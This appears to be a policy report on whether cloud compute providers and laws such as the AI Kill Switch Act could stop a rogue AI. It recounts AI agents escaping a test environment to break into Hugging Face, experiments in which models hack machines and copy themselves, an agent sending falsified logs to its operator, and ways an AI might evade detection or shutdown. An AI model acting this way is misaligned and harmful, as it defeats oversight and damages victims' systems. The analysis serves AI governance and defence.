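In a know-your-customer check, a company verifies a customer's real identity before or during service. Banks have long had to make these checks, but AWS asks new customers only for a working email address and a means of payment. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed extending the checks to cloud companies. BIS, the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, said the checks would help providers recognize customers who might be involved in fraud, theft or terrorism.

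Each company would have to write its own procedure for verifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a business. It would probably have to question American customers too, at least enough to establish they were American. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the rule also provides for audits and warnings about suspicious customers.

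Companies would also have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that the duty would apply when a company knew about the training or knew it was highly likely. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the evidence.

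In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition sought a cheaper way to comply, asking the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own statements about the models they were training. Providers would not have to inspect workloads, but a customer planning an attack would have little reason to answer truthfully.

The rule would also let Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud access for particular foreigners, or for customers in particular countries, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. Heim and colleagues point out that this power depends on a demonstrated pattern of malicious use of American cloud services. Commerce could not use it against a foreign customer because their model might become dangerous, or against any American.

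A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications criticized the identity checks in 2023, before Commerce published the proposal. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that the checks would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues would check only customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models, rather than every foreign customer, which would affect few companies.

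Commerce based the rule on two executive orders. President Trump signed one in the last days of his first term to help identify foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden signed the other in 2023, adding the reports on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakened the case for the training reports but left the older order in place. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since.

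The rule would probably not have sped up the response to the attacks of 2026. A provider can suspend a customer without knowing who the customer is, so verifying identities would not remove whatever caused the delay. CyberGym, whose application OpenAI's agents used on Modal, was a genuine customer. The reporting duty would not have applied to OpenAI because it is American.

Identity checks would be more useful against people who return after a suspension. The administrator of First VPN Service rented servers under false names. Document checks would have made each new account slower and more expensive to open, but only at companies required to do them.

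### SB 1047's duties on cluster operators

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a group of machines with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Biden's executive order required owners to report clusters that met nearly the same thresholds. A cluster of that size contains roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision they use.

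The duties began when a customer rented enough of a cluster to train a "covered model", defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to log the network addresses the customer connected from and keep its records for seven years, in case the state's attorney general asked for them. The operator had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

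Very few customers could have reached that threshold. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the program achieves, and the running time. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of full speed. Their figure looks somewhat high, because the full speed of an H100 in typical training is about 10^15 operations per second. At the same 34%, about 38,000 chips would be enough to finish in 90 days.

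The attacker in the earlier example, who rents eight GPUs to attack hospitals with a model, would need more than 1,100 years to reach the threshold, so SB 1047 would not have required the rental firm to check that customer or prepare to shut the model down. A freely downloadable model can be dangerous on a few machines because someone else has already trained it.

The bill also did not say when an operator had to use its shutdown ability. Providers can already cut off an account, so the duty would mainly have ensured that the largest operators were prepared to do so quickly. The operator would still have decided whether to act, unless the attorney general sought a court order.

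Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that nobody can enforce the voluntary promises AI companies make. Both arguments have merit, but Newsom's is more relevant to compute providers because an attack needs far less computing power than training a large model does.

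A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It puts no duties on cluster operators.

### Providers as inspectors and enforcers

Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but in 2023 still let a Chinese company rent the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because it might drive customers to Chinese providers. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas the US cannot take back an exported chip.

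Under one proposed scheme, a provider would verify any customer whose use exceeded a set number of operations. It could estimate that use from the chip-hours it billed. The provider would also report customers who matched a government list of warning signs and refuse service to those the government named. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training became more efficient.

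Egan and Heim also considered that the customer might be an AI model trying to rent machines to run copies of itself, so they wanted providers to verify that every customer above the threshold was a legitimate legal entity. But a model can look for a provider with weaker checks, as Mythos 5 did when it searched for an email account. Identity checks could stop such a model only if most providers used them, including those that rent out a few chips at a time.

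In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what large customers were doing and enforce the rules. A provider would first list its machines that are powerful enough to train an advanced model. Customers who wanted to use those machines would have to prove their identity and state what they planned to run. Software would then compare the statement with the machines' power use, network traffic and chip activity, and an employee would look into unclear cases.

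Suppose a customer says it will train several small models, but 40,000 chips exchange data as if they were working on a single large one. The provider would ask for an explanation. If the law required developers to notify the government of large training runs, the provider could also demand proof that the customer had done so. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the provider could slow or stop the work, close the account, and report the customer to a regulator.

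Heim and colleagues concede that their proposals would require new legal powers for the US government, including the power to make a provider stop an American developer's training run. They also want formal channels between providers and regulators, a clear division of responsibility, and a way for customers to appeal.

Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by arguing that the scheme would cover a small number of large companies and use mostly billing and technical records. Providers would have to report only cases in which they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limits the intrusion if the government respects the restriction. As a warning, they cite a 2022 case in which the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

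Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a technical safeguard, because a provider cannot hand over data that it cannot read. The customer could use the same hardware to prove one fact about a workload, such as which safety test it had run, without revealing anything else. They acknowledge that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. The method also depends on the customer's cooperation, so it would not help a provider investigate an attacker.

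Customers might also move to countries without such rules. Heim and colleagues recommend an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The US and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not join. Heim and colleagues admit this could damage American chipmakers and would work only while the US and its partners led in chip technology.

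Some providers also have a stake in the customers they would inspect. Google trains its own models, while Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. Both companies in such a partnership benefit from fast AI development, so the provider may be reluctant to report a violation. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections and whistleblower protections, and suggest that governments might have to limit the closest partnerships.

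This scheme could speed up a response more than the other three, because the provider would already be monitoring the workload and would know which official to call. However, it is designed to detect unreported training, not attacks. Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but a provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to recognize such a system.

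During OpenAI's July test, this kind of monitoring would probably have shown nothing unusual, since OpenAI is known to run AI models. The proposed channels might have been more useful. Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, and a regulator with a list of emergency contacts for large AI operators could have put the two companies in touch.

Heim and colleagues say their proposal is a concept that needs more work, and Congress has not adopted it. Recent bills put the main duties on AI developers instead. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another planned bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking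 AI agents and verifying who built them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to that incident, but Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The sponsors had evidently been working on the bill before the news, though the news may have hurried its introduction.

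The draft covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

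The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities or replacing it with an earlier version. These milder measures would matter if a hospital or power company depended on the model.

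The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

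Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where possible, and confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. The draft does not set a limit in hours.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. After a hearing, fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

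### Would the Act reach a cloud provider?

The Act would probably not apply to a company that only rents out machines. The rental firm in the hospital example doesn't offer the model to anyone, and it earns its revenue from GPUs, not from the AI system its customer installed. The Act would also not cover Modal, which supplied a sandbox but did not run OpenAI's model.

A cloud company that sells access to AI models may itself be subject to a shutdown order. AWS offers Claude through Bedrock, so it arguably operates the model and clearly makes it available to others. If AWS earned $500 million from Claude in a year, the secretary could order it to stop serving the model. If the order went only to Anthropic, it might be unclear who had to shut down Claude on AWS's machines.

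The secretary could extend the definition, because the draft requires an annual update of which companies and systems the Act covers. CISA would have to weigh national security, the burden on small businesses and how developers release their models. A later rule might include large GPU rental firms, though a court could object if the rule went too far beyond the law's definition.

For now, the gap matters most if a model escapes. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models could resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet or disabling the switch. The developer could turn off its own machines and still have no control over a copy on rented GPUs. The rental firm could stop that copy, but the draft Act does not require the firm to prepare for this or allow the secretary to order it to stop the copy.

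### What the Act would have changed in July

The Act probably would not have covered OpenAI's July incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no customers and no revenue. However, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. That model might have met the Act's revenue condition.

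The exception for testing is harder to interpret. The draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. The government could argue that the exception stopped applying when they left. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on the test and that "other structured testing" is not defined that way.

Even if the Act had applied, it would not have helped OpenAI notice the agents. The government can issue an order only after it learns of an incident, and a company has 15 days to report one. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. By then, OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model it had found.

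The duty to build a shutdown system might have helped more than the government's power to order its use. With a tested way to stop every copy of the model, OpenAI could have taken less than the hours it needed to begin stopping the test on 19 July, and less than the ten days it needed to find the last version. It would have made no difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff chose to let the test continue.

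### Objections and the bill's prospects

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the Act to stop a cyberattack immediately. The July timeline supports this argument. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require instead of competing to be safer. This is less convincing, because OpenAI had no simple way to stop all its test runs even when there was no federal minimum.

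Thierer also argues that the Act would put American companies at a disadvantage because it would not bind Chinese developers. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports Lieu's answer that the bill does not stop companies from building models or dictate how they build them. A shutdown system would probably be a small expense for a company that has spent $100 million on computing power. Its customers may worry more that the government could suddenly turn off a service they depend on.

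Misuse by the government is a more serious concern. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears for free speech. Thierer thinks such a power would be extremely dangerous if a government abused it. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the new power. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and Anadolu notes that the government would not get direct access to companies' servers. Still, a company could lose days of business before anyone outside the government reviewed an unjustified order.

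Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would avoid that danger because, much like SB 1047, it would require a kill switch but let companies decide whether to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to rush the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

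On 26 November, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

The US government has already interrupted access to advanced models without a kill switch law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It might have been able to keep serving Americans if it had already checked who its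 customers were. Commerce lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

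## Would providers be the first to stop a rogue AI?

Compute providers can cut off a customer within minutes and without a court order, so they might be the first to stop a rogue AI. The argument depends on six claims:

1. A rogue AI needs rented machines.
2. The provider that owns the machines can notice it.
3. The provider may act on suspicion.
4. The provider will choose to act.
5. The block stops the AI.
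6. Nobody else can act sooner.

All six conditions have to be true of the same incident, and whether they are depends heavily on where the AI is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's model stayed on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled. A model that copied itself onto other companies' machines would be harder to stop. METR's analysis of this danger, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), defines agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

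### Machines without a provider

The simplest way for a rogue AI to get machines would be to rent them, but it might have trouble opening an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud services. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion from earlier tests, but warned that models could overcome the remaining obstacles within the next few generations. Those tests included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

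An AI might avoid those checks by using someone else's account. Criminals trade in stolen logins for cloud accounts, often dormant ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*. The AI would still be running on a provider's machines, so the provider could turn it off.

An AI could also break into machines instead of renting them. Air and colleagues rented four GPU machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India, and put a deliberately flawed web application on three of them. They gave a freely downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, a single instruction on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself and its instruction there, and started the copy, which did the same to the third machine. The third and last copy was running on the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

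The targets were easy, since each had one known type of flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had told the model to copy itself. Even so, it often failed. In separate tests against one target, it produced a working copy in 16 of the 48 attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, but it was installing a Qwen model. It could not copy itself because it had no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

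All the machines in this experiment belonged to rental companies. If an AI breaks into a rented machine, the provider can still turn that machine off, although doing so would suspend an innocent customer. But if the machine is in a hospital's basement, only the hospital can turn it off.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an isolated network, in which a model small enough for one GPU kept a self-spreading program going. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the program's copies kept trying until one worked. Many companies and individuals own a GPU, so a program like this would not need a provider.

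An owner can also deliberately run a dangerous model on private hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument that capable, freely downloadable models have made control through large cloud companies partly obsolete, and concludes that such control is necessary but not sufficient. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places where a rogue AI could run are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

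Another possibility is a decentralised compute market, where many separate owners offer their machines through shared software and there may be no central company to receive an abuse report. According to *Ratio1* (2025), AWS suspends accounts for illegal activity, but it is unclear what the known decentralised projects do about it. The paper promotes its authors' own network, which checks the identity of machine owners and can remove those who fall short of its standards. So a decentralised market can have rules and someone to enforce them, but these checks apply to the people supplying machines, and a rogue AI would more likely be a customer.

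*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that pays for its own machines and treats each one as disposable, so that no single company could easily shut it down. The paper presents only a design. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls such agents "unstoppable" and suggests they might hold cryptocurrency, but says that models still cannot copy themselves onto outside machines. That last claim was already out of date in June, because Air and colleagues had published their experiment in May.

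A very capable rogue AI is more likely than a small one to run on a provider's machines, because it needs more hardware. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one GPU, while a larger Qwen model in the same study used two GPUs of a more powerful type. The best commercial models probably need many more, and few people outside data centres have that much equipment.

### What a provider would notice

A rogue AI might not look unusual to the provider. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether dangerous uses of a model would take enough computing power to stand out from ordinary ones, and whether providers could legally and profitably monitor the content of their customers' work on the scale required.

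Attackers already take advantage of this. Kelly and Saade note in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (2025) that malicious accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave like ordinary ones. Some attackers open an account, use it and abandon it before anyone can investigate. Others rent through resellers, which usually know who their customers are but can't see what they do. Tarahomi (2026) of the University of Twente reports that attackers increasingly put only part of their infrastructure in the cloud, which makes the abuse harder to detect.

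A provider might notice a dangerous AI because it has to do more than run. To spread, it has to break into machines or open accounts, and move its weights. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a transfer of that size appears in a provider's traffic records. But AI developers make similar transfers every day. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the same public model from Hugging Face, as any developer might, instead of copying the weights from its own machine.

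Attack traffic is more revealing, but a provider may need a victim's report to recognize it. In that case the victim notices the AI before the provider does, though the provider may still be the first able to stop it.

A provider is more likely to be the first to stop a rogue AI if the AI takes over a customer's account and behaves very differently from that customer. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a thief who used one company's stolen keys to send more than 500,000 requests to AI models in less than eight hours, at a cost of nearly a million dollars. Other thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alarms. An AI that kept its activity close to the customer's normal level might go unnoticed for a long time.

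### Permission and willingness to act

The standard AWS and Google contracts let the companies suspend an account on suspicion, before they know whether a person or an AI is responsible.

Providers have an important advantage over governments, which may need to know who is behind an attack before they can respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organization, in which officials and analysts played members of the US National Security Council responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, the players did not know who was behind it. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but to seek China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could not do both, so much of the response had to wait until they knew who was responsible.

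The participants identified some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. Suspending an account is a much smaller measure of the same kind. Isolating a whole data centre would be harder to justify under a provider's contracts, because most customers there would have done nothing suspicious. The exercises show what the participants thought sensible, but not whether it would have worked.

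Permission to act is less useful to a provider that does not control the software. In a colocation data centre, customers rent space and power for machines they may own. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that runs a hacking agent in such a data centre under a licence from the model's developer. The agent breaks into hundreds of organizations and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the agent or the machines. The data centre's operator could shut the machines down, but might be unwilling, unreachable or itself compromised.

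Whether a provider would choose to act is less certain. Companies act quickly when a customer's program interferes with their own service. In February 2026, for example, Google restricted OpenClaw users, some of whom also reported losing access to Gmail. According to The Indian Express' *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in ‘malicious usage’* (2026), a Google engineer said the company needed to "quickly shut off access" and conceded that some of the customers had not known they were breaking a rule.

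A provider would have less reason to act quickly against a rogue AI that paid its bills and attacked only outsiders. It would have to weigh the harm to those outsiders against the risk of shutting down a legitimate business. But its liability for suspending a customer by mistake would be small, and a company that knowingly kept hosting an AI while it attacked hospitals would face a scandal and probably lawsuits. So most reputable providers would probably act once they had convincing evidence.

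Bulletproof hosts would not be the first to stop a rogue AI, and the AI might need only one of them. Several were disrupted by seizures or other means between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Intel 471, but others remain in business. Such a host may not have enough GPUs to run a large model, but it could still relay traffic for a model running elsewhere.

### Ten accounts at ten providers

Closing an account stops a rogue AI if its only copy runs there, but if there are several copies, someone has to find and stop them all. If the AI keeps copying itself, the outcome depends on whether providers close accounts faster than the AI replaces them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is therefore too sweeping when it claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can reliably copy itself.

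Suppose a rogue AI runs on ten accounts, each at a different provider. Each provider independently closes its account after a random time with a median of one day. If these times follow an exponential distribution, an account still open after a week is as likely to close in the next hour as it was in the first hour. The mean time to closure is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 days.

With ten accounts open, the first closure comes after an average of 1.44/10 days, or about 3.5 hours. Nine accounts are then left, so the next closure takes 1.44/9 days, and so on. The average time until the last one closes is

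1.44 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 4.2 days.

If the first provider to detect the AI immediately warned the other nine, and they all acted at once, every account would close after about 3.5 hours. That would be about 29 times faster than if the providers acted separately, even with no improvement in detection.

Suppose the AI also opens new accounts at random times, averaging two a day. If providers act separately, the average number of live accounts settles at about 2.9 (2 accounts a day × 1.44 days), however many there were at the start. The number will sometimes fall to zero. If the AI can open accounts only from those it already has, it can't open any more after that, but falling from ten accounts to zero takes about 15 days on average. If it can also open them from a machine that no provider controls, it can always start again.

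| Situation | Providers act separately | Providers share each detection immediately |
|---|---|---|
| No new accounts | Last account closes after 4.2 days | All close after 3.5 hours |
| Two new accounts a day, opened from live accounts | All gone after about 15 days | All gone after about 3.4 hours |
| Two new accounts a day, opened from elsewhere | About 2.9 live at any time | About 1.1 live at any time |

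These are averages, and the example favors the providers because it assumes that all ten are equally fast. The lifetimes of phishing sites vary much more than they would under an exponential distribution. With the spread that Moore and Clayton measured in 2007 and the same median of one day, the last of ten accounts would typically survive for about nine days instead of four.

The example also assumes that the other providers could use a warning to find the AI's accounts on their own systems. The first provider might share a network address, a payment card or the fingerprint of a file. If the AI had used a different stolen identity and card at each of ten providers, the others might find little to match. Mistaken warnings would spread as quickly as correct ones, so a legitimate business could lose its accounts at ten providers within minutes.

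An AI that copies itself from every machine it reaches is a harder problem than one that opens two accounts a day. The number of copies tends to grow if each one makes more than one new copy before a provider stops it. If copies last 1.44 days on average, each would need to make only one new copy every 35 hours to keep the number steady. Each copy took about 54 minutes in the experiment by Air and colleagues, but the researchers had prepared a weak target for every step, and a real AI would have to find its own.

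### If the copies spread everywhere

If providers could not keep up, the remaining options would be poor. Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. It assumed an AI that had spread or was likely to spread globally and that threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government.

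One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, because the electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the machines inside, the pulse would probably damage the power grid, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

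Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that translates domain names into network addresses, and nine are based in the US. If all the root servers stopped, most name lookups would probably still work for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the networks would mean reaching hundreds of sites around the world, and Vermeer considers a complete shutdown impossible.

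The last option is to release other AI programs that would hunt down the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks these might be more effective than the other two, but nobody has built them, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be an important part of any response. He also argues that planning before a crisis would let many organizations act quickly in their own areas, so no country would have to attempt a single drastic measure. Providers that had agreed in advance how to warn one another would be among those organizations.

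### How providers share warnings now

For years, hosting companies have cooperated against abuse mostly by agreeing on good practice. In 2015, for example, i2Coalition and M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, published guidelines to help cloud and hosting companies prevent, detect and deal with abuse (collaboration announced in CircleID, 2015). Such guidelines help a provider handle its own customers, but a provider can't learn from them what another provider has just found.

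The Global Signal Exchange passes on specific warnings. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Oxford Information Labs launched it with Google's support in January 2025, starting with 40 million web addresses and domain names. According to a Google Cloud Community post, it now offers more than a billion signals from over 50 sources and is meant to work in real time. Tarre (2026) reports in *Cifas joins global fraud-sharing network in crackdown* that the fraud-prevention body Cifas connected its nearly 800 members in July. The network also includes infrastructure providers and police.

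The exchange is designed to combat scams, so its members share things like suspicious links, domain names and network addresses. A network address could help a relay host recognize an attacker, but it would be of little use in finding a model that ran quietly on rented GPUs and sent all its traffic through other companies.

A registrar's decision to suspend a domain name could automatically alert the company hosting the site, but in May 2026 the industry was still exploring how to do this (dotmagazine, 2026). Several organizations, including NetBeacon and CleanDNS, already collect abuse reports, check them and send them to the right company.

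In a study that Microsoft partly funded, Kelly and Saade propose a consortium specifically for cloud providers. It would begin with American companies of all sizes and later admit reputable foreign ones and security firms. They advise against making government agencies standing members. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would encourage providers to join a consortium. Providers with a good programme against abuse could be exempted from checking foreign customers' identities, and membership would count in their favour. The rule does not appear to have taken effect.

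The consortium would rely on federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection model on its own data and shares what the model has learned without sharing customer records. That would protect privacy and could help small providers recognize attacks that only large ones had seen. To produce the immediate warning in the ten-account example, providers would also need a way to report a particular account or address within minutes.

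*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers report each customer's total computing power to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. It also recommends that providers exchange information with each other, because a customer could stay under a limit by splitting work among several of them. Reporting twice a year may be enough to enforce export controls, but a rogue AI would have months between reports in which to spread.

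None of these networks appears to publish how long a company takes to impose a block after another company warns it. The best figures come from a narrower arrangement, in which GitHub reports leaked keys to AWS. Those reports led to a block within about two minutes in the 2023 tests, but only after several hours in the 2026 test. Software can handle such reports, but an employee would need to investigate a warning that an account "seems to be running a rogue AI".

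### Developers, victims, courts and governments

If a rogue AI is still on its developer's own machines, the developer should be able to act before a provider. The developer can read the model's output, knows what the model is supposed to be doing and can stop every copy on those machines. OpenAI had these advantages in 2026 and still let its agents continue. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since conceded it could have responded sooner to early signs.

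Hugging Face, a victim, cut off the agents about a week before OpenAI stopped the test. There is no public evidence that any compute provider blocked them first.

Victims have a strong reason to act quickly and can protect their own systems without permission. Help Net Security reports that an underground service reselling stolen AI access has had several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. In those cases, the victims apparently acted before the model companies did.

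A victim has to notice the intrusion first, though, and many do not. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have affected them. Some may already have known, but OpenAI would hardly have needed to send so many notices if victims reliably detected the agents themselves. Even a victim that notices can protect only itself, and the AI can move on to another target.

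The developer loses its advantage once a copy of the AI is running on someone else's machines, because it can't turn that copy off. A provider is most likely to stop the AI first in this situation, especially if a victim has already reported the attack.

Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the most realistic way to force a shutdown if the provider refuses to act. A judge can order a company to turn off its machines, but someone first has to find the machines, identify the company and persuade the judge. In the Parler case, a ruling took ten days. A judge could act faster in an emergency, but an AI that can copy itself in an hour might be running on other machines by the time the order arrived.

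Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut off a data centre's electricity. Even if they could, the machines might keep running on backup power, as they did in two recent incidents when data centres lost their connection to the grid. Forcing network companies to disconnect a data centre would also be difficult, because officials would have to reach every company that connected it, and a single missed connection could be enough to keep the AI online.

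Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI in a known location. In an extreme emergency, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. If the AI could move faster than they could issue an order, cutting the power would probably achieve nothing. They criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and giving too little attention to how anyone would do it. The AI Kill Switch Act is partly an exception, because it would require AI companies to build shutdown systems in advance.

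A government would also have to find out about the AI. Participants in RAND's exercises recognized that US officials had limited ability to monitor what an AI was doing and would need information from the owners and operators of the affected networks. The first warning would probably come from a private company, even if the government gave the final order.
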